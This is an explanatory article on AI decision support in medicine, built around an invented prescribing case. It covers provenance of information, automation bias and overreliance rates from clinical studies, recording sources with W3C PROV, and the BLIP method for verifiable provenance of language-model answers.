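# Showing the sources behind AI decision support, and keeping people in control of the decision

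## What provenance, decision support and automation bias are

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation, and the person then makes the decision. Examples include flight computers that diagnose a fault and suggest a response to the pilot, and programs that rank job applicants for a recruiter. The person may follow the recommendation, change it or ignore it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override.

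Medicine has had to define decision support carefully because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must decide which software to regulate as a medical device. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes a broad family of tools, including alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, ready-made sets of orders for a given condition, summaries of patient data, and help with diagnosis. The FDA leaves some of this software outside its device rules if it meets certain conditions. Two of these are that the software informs a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it, and that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

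That second condition is important. A clinician can review the basis for a recommendation only if it is on the screen or within easy reach, and even then she may not read it.

### From the record to the decision

Take an invented case. A hospital runs an assistant that advises doctors on prescriptions. It contains a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A patient takes a blood-thinning drug, and the assistant recommends halving the dose. Three claims stand under the recommendation (a claim is a single statement that can be true or false):

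1. The patient's kidney function is 28.
2. Under a clinical guideline, doctors halve the dose when kidney function is below 30.
3. Patients in a trial had fewer bleeds at the lower dose.

The figure of 28 is an estimate of how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter in a minute. In a healthy young adult, it is about 100. The kidneys clear this drug from the body, so it builds up when they are weak.

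In fact, the reading of 28 is nine days old, and a newer reading of 41 is stored in another computer system. The assistant quoted the guideline correctly. The trial exists, but it does not support the third claim.

The recommendation began with an original record, a laboratory's dated result from a blood test. A transfer program copied that result into the hospital's main database. A later test gave 41, but that result went into a system that does not feed the database. So the database is out of date, even though every entry in it is accurate.

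The next step was retrieval, in which software searches for material relevant to the question. It looked up the patient's latest kidney reading and searched a document library for passages on the drug. The search worked as designed, since 28 was the latest reading in the database. The model then wrote the recommendation from the reading, the guideline passage and the trial report. It reproduced the guideline's threshold accurately, but it also wrote a sentence about bleeding that the trial does not support.

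The screen is the last stage before the doctor decides, and its layout determines what information she can weigh. If it shows 28 without a date, she has no cue that the number is old. Her decision is a human control point, a step where the process waits for a person to approve, change or stop the outcome.

The recommendation has two faults, which may look exactly alike on the screen. The error in the first claim arose between two databases, and the error in the third arose inside the model. An older kind of system, which applies stored if-then rules and has no language model, would also have made the first error but not the third. The second claim quotes the guideline word for word, so a conscientious doctor who checks only the guideline will become more confident in the recommendation, even though its main reason no longer holds because 41 is above the threshold.

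The mixture of inputs is realistic. The FDA's examples of medical information that such software may use include single laboratory results, practice guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.

### Provenance, explanation and confidence

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what people and programs did to it before it reached the user. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets technical standards for the web. Its *PROV-Overview* (2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which others can use to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. For the reading of 28, the entities are the blood sample and the filed result, the activities are the test and the transfer to the database, and the people are the laboratory staff.

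Provenance, as defined here, provides material for assessing a claim but doesn't guarantee that the assessment will be favorable. The third claim in the invented case could have a flawless record of its origin, with the right trial, page and retrieval date, and still be false. A citation, meaning a visible link from a claim to the source offered in its support, shows the reader where to look, but someone still has to check the source.

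An explanation, unlike provenance, describes why the model produced a particular output from its input. "The assistant recommended half the dose because 28 is below 30" is a correct explanation however old the 28 is. Checking whether that value still describes the patient requires provenance. When a language model writes out its own reasons, those reasons are further claims that also need support.

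A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be right. Such scores are usually tested for calibration, which means that about nine in ten of the recommendations scored at 90% should turn out right. Calibration is measured across many cases, so it reveals little about the one patient whose newer reading never reached the database. Any score computed from the old reading of 28 inherits that reading's defect. Reliable scores may also be unavailable. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several conditions that lead people to depend too much on language models, including current models' inability to estimate their own uncertainty reliably, frictionless interfaces, and organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative.

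A designer who has supplied one of the three may easily assume that the other two are covered. In the invented case, a doctor could see a sound explanation and a score of 95%, and she could tell that something was wrong only from the date on the laboratory record.

### Ironies of automation

The concern that people are bad at checking machines is older than AI advice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem for operators of industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers often see operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are largely watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

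Automation makes both jobs, watching and taking over, harder. Skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may have become inexperienced by the time he has to take over, when something unusual is probably wrong with the plant. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments going back to 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Managers had tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A box for doctors to tick may fail to secure their attention for the same reason.

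Bainbridge's deeper point is that a company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is deciding well. If his judgement was inadequate for the decision, it is unclear by what standard he can accept or reject the computer's answer. She called this "an impossible task". At best, the operator can judge at a general level whether a decision looks acceptable. If he must check the details, the computer has to use methods and criteria he can follow, at a pace he can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. Otherwise, when he disagrees with the computer, he cannot trace back through the steps to find where they diverged.

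This last demand is close to the modern case for showing sources, but it applies only in part. Bainbridge wrote a short argument that drew on other people's studies, and her operators were controlling a process that kept changing, sometimes with seconds to act. She ended by remarking that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A doctor with ten minutes and a link to the laboratory record is far better placed than a control-room operator responding to an alarm, and a doctor with forty prescriptions to sign before lunch is somewhere in between.

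### Automation bias and its two errors

In the 1990s aviation psychologists studied the problem in the laboratory and named it automation bias. By then flight computers did "cognitive" work as well as steering, such as planning fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing malfunctions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of glass cockpits, in which screens replace the older dials, and described the bias as "recently documented". They used the term for relying on an automated cue as a mental shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to overlook what the automation fails to flag, despite contrary evidence.

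Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that shows how researchers distinguish omission errors from commission errors. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they followed a moving target with a joystick while monitoring gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. In six of the hundred events, the aid stayed silent when a response was needed, and in six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.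 Students made an omission error if they did nothing when the aid was silent, and a commission error if they followed an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

The aided students missed 2.44 of the six silent events on average, against 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. Ordinary inattention cannot account for the difference, because it would have affected both groups. The aided students also got more of the hundred events right overall. Automation bias can therefore exist in a system that is worth having on balance, and finding it is not by itself a reason to switch the system off.

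Both errors can occur in a single decision. If the doctor in the invented case halves the dose because the screen recommends it, while the reading of 41 is a few clicks away in the other system, she makes a commission error. She also makes an omission error if, without the assistant, she would have looked for a newer reading, but she didn't look because nothing on the screen suggested there was one. If no newer reading existed, she would have been unlucky rather than biased, because the definition requires contrary evidence that the person could have found. Visible sources might help by making contrary evidence easier to reach, but they can't help with a record that no link leads to.

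Researchers have since found the same pattern outside aviation. The real study closest to the invented case is *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, in which participants prescribed with computer alerts in some scenarios and without them in others. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors, but incorrect alerts led participants to make both omission and commission errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, uses the aviation definition unchanged.

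Automation complacency is a related concept that researchers long treated separately from automation bias. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. It is less clear whether language models make these problems worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the content deserves, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

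### Overreliance and underreliance

A tendency is hard to compare between two interfaces, so researchers count decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the now common terms "overreliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "underreliance" for rejecting correct advice. Earlier writers on automation called these misuse and disuse. Overreliance and underreliance are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude, and a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. If users report high trust in an assistant on a questionnaire, researchers therefore still cannot tell whether those users catch its mistakes.

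Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. The user accepts 7 of the wrong ones and rejects 9 of the 90 right ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Recommendation wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the user accepts, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. The underreliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the user rejects, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. If the user corrects every wrong recommendation she rejects, and every right one she rejects leads to a wrong decision, she and the system together are right 81 + 3 = 84 times out of 100, compared with 90 for the system alone.

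The 70% looks like the scandal here, yet the 10% does the damage. The seven wrong recommendations that the user accepted would have been wrong without her as well. She gained three decisions by catching errors and lost nine by rejecting good advice. More generally, if she accepts a share *o* of the wrong recommendations and rejects a share *u* of the right ones, the pair is right

90 × (1 − *u*) + 10 × (1 − *o*)

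times, which exceeds 90 only when 1 − *o* is greater than 9*u*. With underreliance at 10%, she would have to catch nine of the ten errors merely to draw level with the system. Catching all ten would put her one ahead.

Making people more suspicious of every recommendation can therefore backfire. If a warning leads this user to catch one more error but reject two more good recommendations, it brings the pair down to 83. She needs to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which a computer aid actually made results worse. The operators still made every decision themselves, and now had to check the computer as well.

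The calculation counts all mistakes as equally bad, but they seldom are. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is the more serious failure for the community health workers it studied. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, but one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. This argument is sound where the fallback is safe, which in the invented hospital would depend on the patient. If the newer reading had been 22 instead of 41, a doctor who rejected the advice would have left a patient with failing kidneys on a full dose of a blood thinner.

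Published rates of overreliance can count different things. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure, in which participants answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. It counts as overreliance only the cases in which a person gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one. The measure therefore leaves out any of the seven accepted errors above that the user would have made on her own. This isolates the harm done by the advice, but it requires an extra step that few working doctors would tolerate. The simpler rate needs only a record of what the user accepted and a reliable list of which recommendations were wrong. Neither rate includes omission errors unless the researcher also counts the absence of advice as an output.

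## Estimating how often users will accept a wrong recommendation

Anyone planning a decision-support system needs to know how often it will be wrong and what share of its errors users will accept. Published figures for that share range from about 10% to about 80%. Much of the spread comes from differences between users and tasks, but researchers also divide by different totals. In one lung-pathology trial, twelve mistakes give a rate of either 0.2% or 10%, depending on the denominator.

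Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 1999 flight-simulation experiment, described in the previous section, is a useful starting point because half the students had no aid. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, a gap of 38 percentage points. However, the students were novices, and nobody's safety was at stake.

Commission errors are harder to measure in this way because students without an aid receive no wrong instructions to follow. Counting how often aided students obeyed wrong instructions doesn't show how many would have made the same mistake unprompted. Several of the later medical studies have this gap too.

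### Radiologists and a wrong second opinion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how wrong AI suggestions affected 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a normal or benign finding to a probable cancer. Beside each image was a rating supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system and made 12 of its last 40 suggestions wrong.

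Inexperienced readers chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Experience clearly helped, but more than half of the experienced readers' ratings were wrong when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestions were right, the two groups differed by less than three points. A head of department who looked only at those cases would not have guessed that the experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the other group.

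The experiment is a limited guide to practice. The AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than most hospitals would tolerate. It is unclear how this affects the result, though frequent errors might make readers warier than they would be with a system that is seldom wrong. The percentages also compare scores with right and wrong advice, but not scores without advice. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 70% alone, which is a guess for illustration, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 50 points and right ones raised it by 10. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes simulated reading experiments in general as sources of hypotheses, and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not yet establish how large or lasting the effects are.

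In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper divide between junior and senior readers. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports, without images, of 15 invented breast cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. Every case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it, and each resident saw only one.

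The ten early-stage residents chose the right management, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases with sound estimates and 45.3% of cases with wrong ones. The accuracy of the ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, changed little, from 90.7% to 89.3%. In the cancer cases, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, but these percentages are imprecise because ten residents and five cancers make only 50 decisions. The residents were right in 23 of 25 decisions with sound estimates and 12 of 25 with wrong ones.

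One likely reason the advanced residents held firm, when the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did not, is that the AI's errors were easier for them to see. A written report that describes a suspicious mass contradicts a low risk estimate printed under it, while a radiologist looking at a mammogram has to find and interpret the mass first. The residents' ratings of their confidence in the AI estimate fit this explanation, with a median of 5 out of 5 for sound estimates and 1 for wrong ones. The result is probably better evidence about conspicuous errors than about senior doctors in general.

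### What a rate of 7% counts

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure in pathology in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a laboratory needs for a direct DNA test.

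In 38 assessments, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side, and an expert who had been on the right side when working alone ended up on the wrong side with the AI. The researchers divided 38 by all 560 assisted assessments and reported an automation bias rate of about 7%.

The rate at which experts accept wrong recommendations is higher than 7%, because the 560 cases include every one in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of the 20 images, the experts faced wrong advice 140 times, and 38 is 27% of that. If it was on the wrong side for only 3 images, the rate is 45%. Both figures leave out the cases in which an expert was already wrong and the AI confirmed the mistake.

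The figure of 38 may also be too high. Estimates of tumour cells by eye vary a good deal, and some experts would have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI. The experiment had no second unaided round to measure this.

The AI also led the experts to correct 29 wrong assessments, fewer than the 38 right ones they abandoned. In the same experiment, their average error in estimating the percentage fell from roughly 14 points to 12. A designer who measured only average error would have called the system a success, even though it did slightly more harm than good around the threshold that decides whether a test goes ahead.

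Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The number of overturned judgements was 19 out of 280 both with and without it, but the mistaken estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to put much trust in either finding. A measure that Rosbach and colleagues calculated from nearly all the assisted assessments is more reliable. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate outright), the experts' average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when time was short.

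In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance, and the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of them. Accuracy fell after the AI's input in 32 readings, of which 12 met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Those 12 are 0.2% of all readings and 10% of the wrong predictions. The 0.2% depends on how often that model was wrong, so only the 10% can be applied to a system with a different error rate. Even the 10% is a narrow measure, because it covers only readings that the AI made worse.

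Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard and colleagues reported in a 2012 review of other medical fields, and take this as a sign that the bias is robust. That inference is weak because a rate calculated over all cases depends on how often the system errs, so two studies can report similar rates even when their users behave quite differently.

### Advice from language models

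Teaching users about AI does not remove the risk that they will accept a wrong recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025) in which erroneous advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had trained in AI literacy.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to make the missing comparison for commission errors. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated possible diagnoses, but the physician saw these in only some of the consultations. The researchers could therefore estimate how often a physician would arrive at the AI's wrong diagnosis without having seen it.

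When the AI was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of assisted consultations and 38.8% of unassisted ones. The 55.8% overstates overreliance, because about two-thirds of those matches would probably have occurred without the AI. The researchers had picked difficult cases, in which the same symptoms could mislead both the physician and the AI. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from assistance slightly reducing these errors to greatly increasing them. Across all cases, assistance raised the share of consultations in which the physician's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the paper's three affiliations is the company that makes the assistant, so an independent replication would be useful.

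All these studies measure whether the user ends up right or wrong, but users can often also admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how AI advice affects their willingness to do so in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and a fairly weak model so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong.

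Among people who were not paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with access to it answered 9.2% correctly. Both percentages are of all questions asked, including those that people declined to answer. In one experiment, people without AI got 28% right, declined 32% and got 40% wrong. With AI, the figures were 11%, 2% and 87%. In the experiment that recorded confidence, it was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

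Small financial stakes helped a little. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked for advice less often and got more answers right. In the experiment where the advice appeared automatically, correct answers rose from 7% to 14%. People still declined only 7% of the questions, while those who faced the same stakes without AI declined 39%.

Participants may have been reasonable to follow the wrong advice, since they did not know which model they were using and had little reason to suspect that it failed on exactly this kind of question. Marcoccia and colleagues seem too quick to argue that the wrong advice rules out sensible delegation. It is harder to excuse participants for giving up answers they would have got right alone. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is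 usually right, as it would be in any system worth installing.

The experiments are useful to designers mainly because they show that "I don't know" responses are worth counting. In the hypothetical hospital, the doctor does the equivalent when she orders a new blood test or phones the laboratory. If the log records only whether she accepted or rejected the halved dose, designers won't be able to tell that she has stopped making these checks.

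Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports another experiment, in which 359 participants answered questions with optional help from ChatGPT. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The gap of about 13 points means they were only somewhat able to tell good answers from bad.

### A hospital trial that found no copying

A large trial with real patients contrasts with all this. It tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and then sends the specialist a report with the patient's history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. They analysed 2,069 patients of 111 specialists in two Chinese medical centres.

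Tao and colleagues examined whether specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. They tested whether a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, could tell the notes specialists wrote after reading a PreA report from those they wrote without one. It did about as well as guessing. Separate comparisons of history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering and treatment plans also showed no significant differences. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption.

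This result is good evidence against large-scale copying. If specialists had pasted in the chatbot's phrases, or begun ordering many more tests because it suggested them, the two sets of notes should have looked different. But an occasional wrong diagnosis would not create such a difference. A note with a mistaken diagnosis of asthma looks like any other note that says asthma, whether the mistake began with the doctor or the chatbot. If the chatbot's errors differ from patient to patient, they form no pattern for a classifier to learn. Finding them would require identifying the reports that were wrong and checking what each specialist did next, but the test compared whole groups of notes.

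PreA's diagnoses agreed with those in the specialist's notes in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the notes recorded no diagnosis. The two therefore agreed in more than nine in ten of the cases that could be compared. This could be because both were usually right or because specialists tended to go along with PreA's report, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone.

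The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, so they had little time to take in a wrong suggestion, but also little time to check one. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named the preliminary diagnoses as a valuable feature, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the diagnoses did not influence them. The trial does not give designers an acceptance rate, and it certainly does not show that the rate is zero.

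### What raises and lowers the rate

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. The review confirms some of the causes of automation bias found in earlier reviews and adds others, such as users' knowledge of AI and the complexity of its explanations. Four causes are the most useful to a designer because she can assess them before the system is built.

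Expertise in the task usually lowers acceptance of wrong advice but does not eliminate it. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step scale of professional experience. Reliance also varied with confidence. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when they could see the AI's estimate relied on it more.

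Users are more likely to accept a wrong recommendation when their workload is high. Total mental load matters more than the number of tasks, since a single task can overload a doctor if it is hard enough. The countdown in the pathology experiment imposed a mild form of this load, and Rosbach and colleagues concede that real pressure in a laboratory comes from the backlog of cases.

The cause that designers can influence most may be how hard the system's recommendations are to check. The harder they are to check, the more likely users are to trust the system too much. In the invented hospital, the newer kidney reading sits in a separate system, so a designer should expect doctors to miss a recommendation that overlooks it far more often than one that misquotes a guideline they can open with one click. A later section discusses whether showing sources on the screen lowers the rate at which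 users accept wrong recommendations.

A more accurate system earns more trust, and people who trust a system examine it less, as Romeo and Conti describe. Users may therefore accept a larger share of its errors, but fewer errors can still get through in total. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and users accept 40% of the errors, so 40 get through. An improved version is wrong in only 20 cases, and users accept 80% of those errors, so 16 get through. Even if users accepted every error, only 20 would get through. But a designer who still assumes 40% acceptance will expect 8 errors to get through, half the actual number.

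Telling users to be sceptical does not seem to help. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes two image-classification experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which the quality of the AI's advice declined during the session. Calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it. This fits the arithmetic of the previous section, where a user who becomes suspicious of all advice rejects more good advice than bad.

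### Choosing a planning figure

The number to plan with is the overreliance rate. The table puts the studies that allow it on roughly that footing.

| Users | Outcome when the advice was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 80.2% of ratings wrong | 20.3% wrong with right advice |
| Most experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 54.5% of ratings wrong | 17.7% wrong with right advice |
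| Early-stage residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 54.7% of management choices wrong | 22.7% wrong with right advice |
| Advanced residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 10.7% of management choices wrong | 9.3% wrong with right advice |
| Family physicians (Cusacovich and colleagues) | 55.8% of first diagnoses matched the AI's error | 38.8% matched it with the AI hidden |
| ChatGPT users (Futurism) | 79.8% of wrong advice followed | 92.7% of right advice followed |
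| Pathologists (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*) | 10% of wrong predictions led to strict harm | none |

The first four rows are upper bounds on how often users accept a wrong recommendation, because a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a different wrong answer. The last row is closer to a lower bound.

There is no formula for using these rows to forecast the rate for a new system. As a working rule, it seems reasonable to assume that qualified professionals will accept 50% of wrong recommendations, and that novices, or people who cannot readily check the answer, will accept 80%. A figure near 10% is defensible only if the users are specialists, the evidence is in front of them and the errors are likely to look odd. Errors caused by stale data don't meet the last condition, because a kidney reading of 28 looks as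 plausible as one of 41.

The number of wrong recommendations that reach patients depends on volume as well as the acceptance rate. If the hospital's assistant makes 2,000 recommendations a month and 3% are wrong, doctors face 60 wrong recommendations. If they accept 10% of these, 6 reach patients. At 50%, 30 do, and at 80%, 48 do. If 6 would be tolerable and 30 would not, the design is safe enough only if the most optimistic row of the table is correct, and the hospital needs another protection that does not depend on the prescribing doctor noticing the error.

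To estimate the harm that the system adds, the designer should subtract the errors that users would have made without it, which were most of the errors in the family-physician study. This subtraction is irrelevant to whether a patient is safe, because the patient receives the wrong dose whether or not the system caused the error. Problems that the system fails to flag need a separate estimate. The designer could start with the 41% from the flight simulation, although students using a joystick are a poor model of clinicians on a ward.

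It is safer to guess too high than too low. A designer who plans for 50% and later measures 10% may be able to relax some checks. But if she plans for 10% and the rate is actually 50%, she lets through five times as many errors as she allowed for, and may not find out until someone looks for them. She should therefore use the estimate only until she has tested the system's intended users on realistic cases that include recommendations known to be wrong, and compared them with a group that receives no advice.

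## Recording where each piece of information came from

A doctor can notice that a kidney reading is nine days old only if a program recorded its date and passed it on. So the designer has to decide what the system will record before deciding what the screen will show. The system should store the six fields below for every item a recommendation is based on. The right-hand column shows their values for the reading of 28 in the invented hospital.

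| Field | Purpose | Entry for the kidney reading |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifier and version | Lets anyone find the same item again, and not a later edition | Laboratory result 5531, version 1 |
| Exact passage or field | Points to the words or number used | Field "estimated filtration rate", value 28 |
| Time created | Shows how old the information is | Blood drawn 3 March, 08:30; result filed 11:40 |
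| Time retrieved | Shows what the system could have known | 12 March, 10:15 |
| Transformations | Show where an error could have entered | Calculated from the blood test; copied to the main database 3 March, 12:00 |
| Person or program responsible | Shows whom to ask or what to repair | Laboratory technician; transfer program; assistant, with model version |

The "time created" field would have shown the reading's age. A system that logged only the time retrieved would date it 12 March, so a nine-day-old result would look new.

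### The W3C model

Laboratories, databases and assistants often come from different suppliers, so their records need a common form. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines one, with exact types for the entities, activities and people in W3C's general definition of provenance. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, even an idea. A car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge can count as two entities. By the same reasoning, the laboratory's result and the database's copy of it are two entities, although both contain the number 28. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. People are one kind of agent, a type that also includes organisations and programs. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's work.

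Seven core relations connect these types. An activity `used` an entity, and an entity `wasGeneratedBy` an activity. One entity `wasDerivedFrom` another. An activity `wasAssociatedWith` an agent, an entity `wasAttributedTo` an agent, and one agent `actedOnBehalfOf` another. One activity `wasInformedBy` another if it used an unspecified entity that the other generated.

In PROV's text notation, the record of the kidney reading looks like this. The listing leaves out the lines that only declare each name.

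```
wasGeneratedBy(sample, blood_draw, 2026-03-03T08:30:00)
used(blood_test, sample, 2026-03-03T09:20:00)
wasGeneratedBy(lab_result_28, blood_test, 2026-03-03T11:40:00)
used(transfer, lab_result_28, 2026-03-03T12:00:00)
wasGeneratedBy(database_copy_28, transfer, 2026-03-03T12:00:00)
used(write_advice, database_copy_28, 2026-03-12T10:15:00)
wasGeneratedBy(claim_1, write_advice, 2026-03-12T10:15:04)

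wasDerivedFrom(lab_result_28, sample)
wasDerivedFrom(database_copy_28, lab_result_28)
wasDerivedFrom(claim_1, database_copy_28)

wasAssociatedWith(blood_test, technician, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(technician, laboratory)
wasAssociatedWith(transfer, transfer_program, -)
wasAssociatedWith(write_advice, assistant, -)
```

The first line gives the date that matters, which is when the blood sample was taken. A program starts at the claim on the screen, follows the `wasDerivedFrom` lines back through the database copy and the laboratory result to the blood sample, and then looks up that date. If it stopped earlier, it could find the wrong date. For example, if the hospital had reloaded its database on 11 March, the copy would carry that date and the reading would look one day old. Developers do not need to write the notation by hand, because a Python library called prov has classes for the types and relations.

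W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates the use of such a record with a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She follows the record back through the steps that produced the chart, finds nothing wrong with them, and discovers that the underlying government dataset lacks one postal code. The agency issues a revised dataset, and the chart's maker draws a new chart. The times recorded for the two charts show that the corrected one appeared about a month after the first. A hospital could also follow such a record forward. If the laboratory corrected a result, software could list every recommendation derived from it.

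No field in the hospital's record would have revealed the newer reading of 41. PROV's relations are in the past tense because they describe what happened. Nobody searched the system that holds that reading, so no activity used it and it does not appear in the record.

A designer can narrow this gap by recording the search as an activity, with a list of the systems it covered. Software can then compare that list with the hospital's inventory of systems that hold kidney results and display any that the search left out. This check is only as reliable as the inventory.

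### Text retrieved from documents

The last `wasDerivedFrom` line in the listing is less certain than the other two. A transfer program copies one field into another, so the source of the copy is clear. Software that uses a language model has a record of which documents it gave the model, but not of which sentences shaped the answer. W3C cautions that using something does not establish that the result was derived from it. For example, a painter may mix a paint and never put it on the canvas, and the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. The standard does not specify how to establish that a derivation took place.

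Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) propose a test in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*. They were working with journalists who extract officers' names from police use-of-force records, which span over 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. The journalists often had to review the whole document to be sure of a model's answer.

The test is whether a few sentences are enough to reproduce the answer. Suppose a model *L*, given a full text *T* and a question *Q*, returns the answer *A*. A subset *P* of the sentences in *T* counts as verifiable provenance if the same model, given only *P* and the same question, returns an equivalent answer:

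*L*(*P*, *Q*) ≡ *L*(*T*, *Q*) = *A*

The subset is minimal if removing any one sentence from it changes the answer.

Testing every subset is hopeless, because a text of *n* sentences has 2ⁿ of them. Lin and colleagues also tried deleting one sentence at a time and asking the question again after each deletion. On scientific papers averaging about 9,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), this took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as the original question. Their program, BLIP, is much faster because it works in two phases:

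1. BLIP cuts the text into 20 equal blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the original answer comes back. If that hasn't happened after about eight blocks, BLIP switches to a binary search for the number of blocks needed.
2. BLIP then works backwards through the remaining sentences, deleting one, then two, then four, for as long as the answer stays the same. When a deletion changes the answer, it restores those sentences and starts again with a batch of one. It repeats the whole pass until a pass removes nothing.

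Working backwards saves money because the start of the text stays the same from one query to the next, and model providers charge less for text that the model has just processed.

On five sets of questions about scientific papers, Wikipedia pages, contracts and medicine, the recommended version of BLIP returned about 3% to 11% of the text in 4 to 10 seconds. Running it cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question, so doing both costs 2.1 to 2.4 times as much as asking the question alone.

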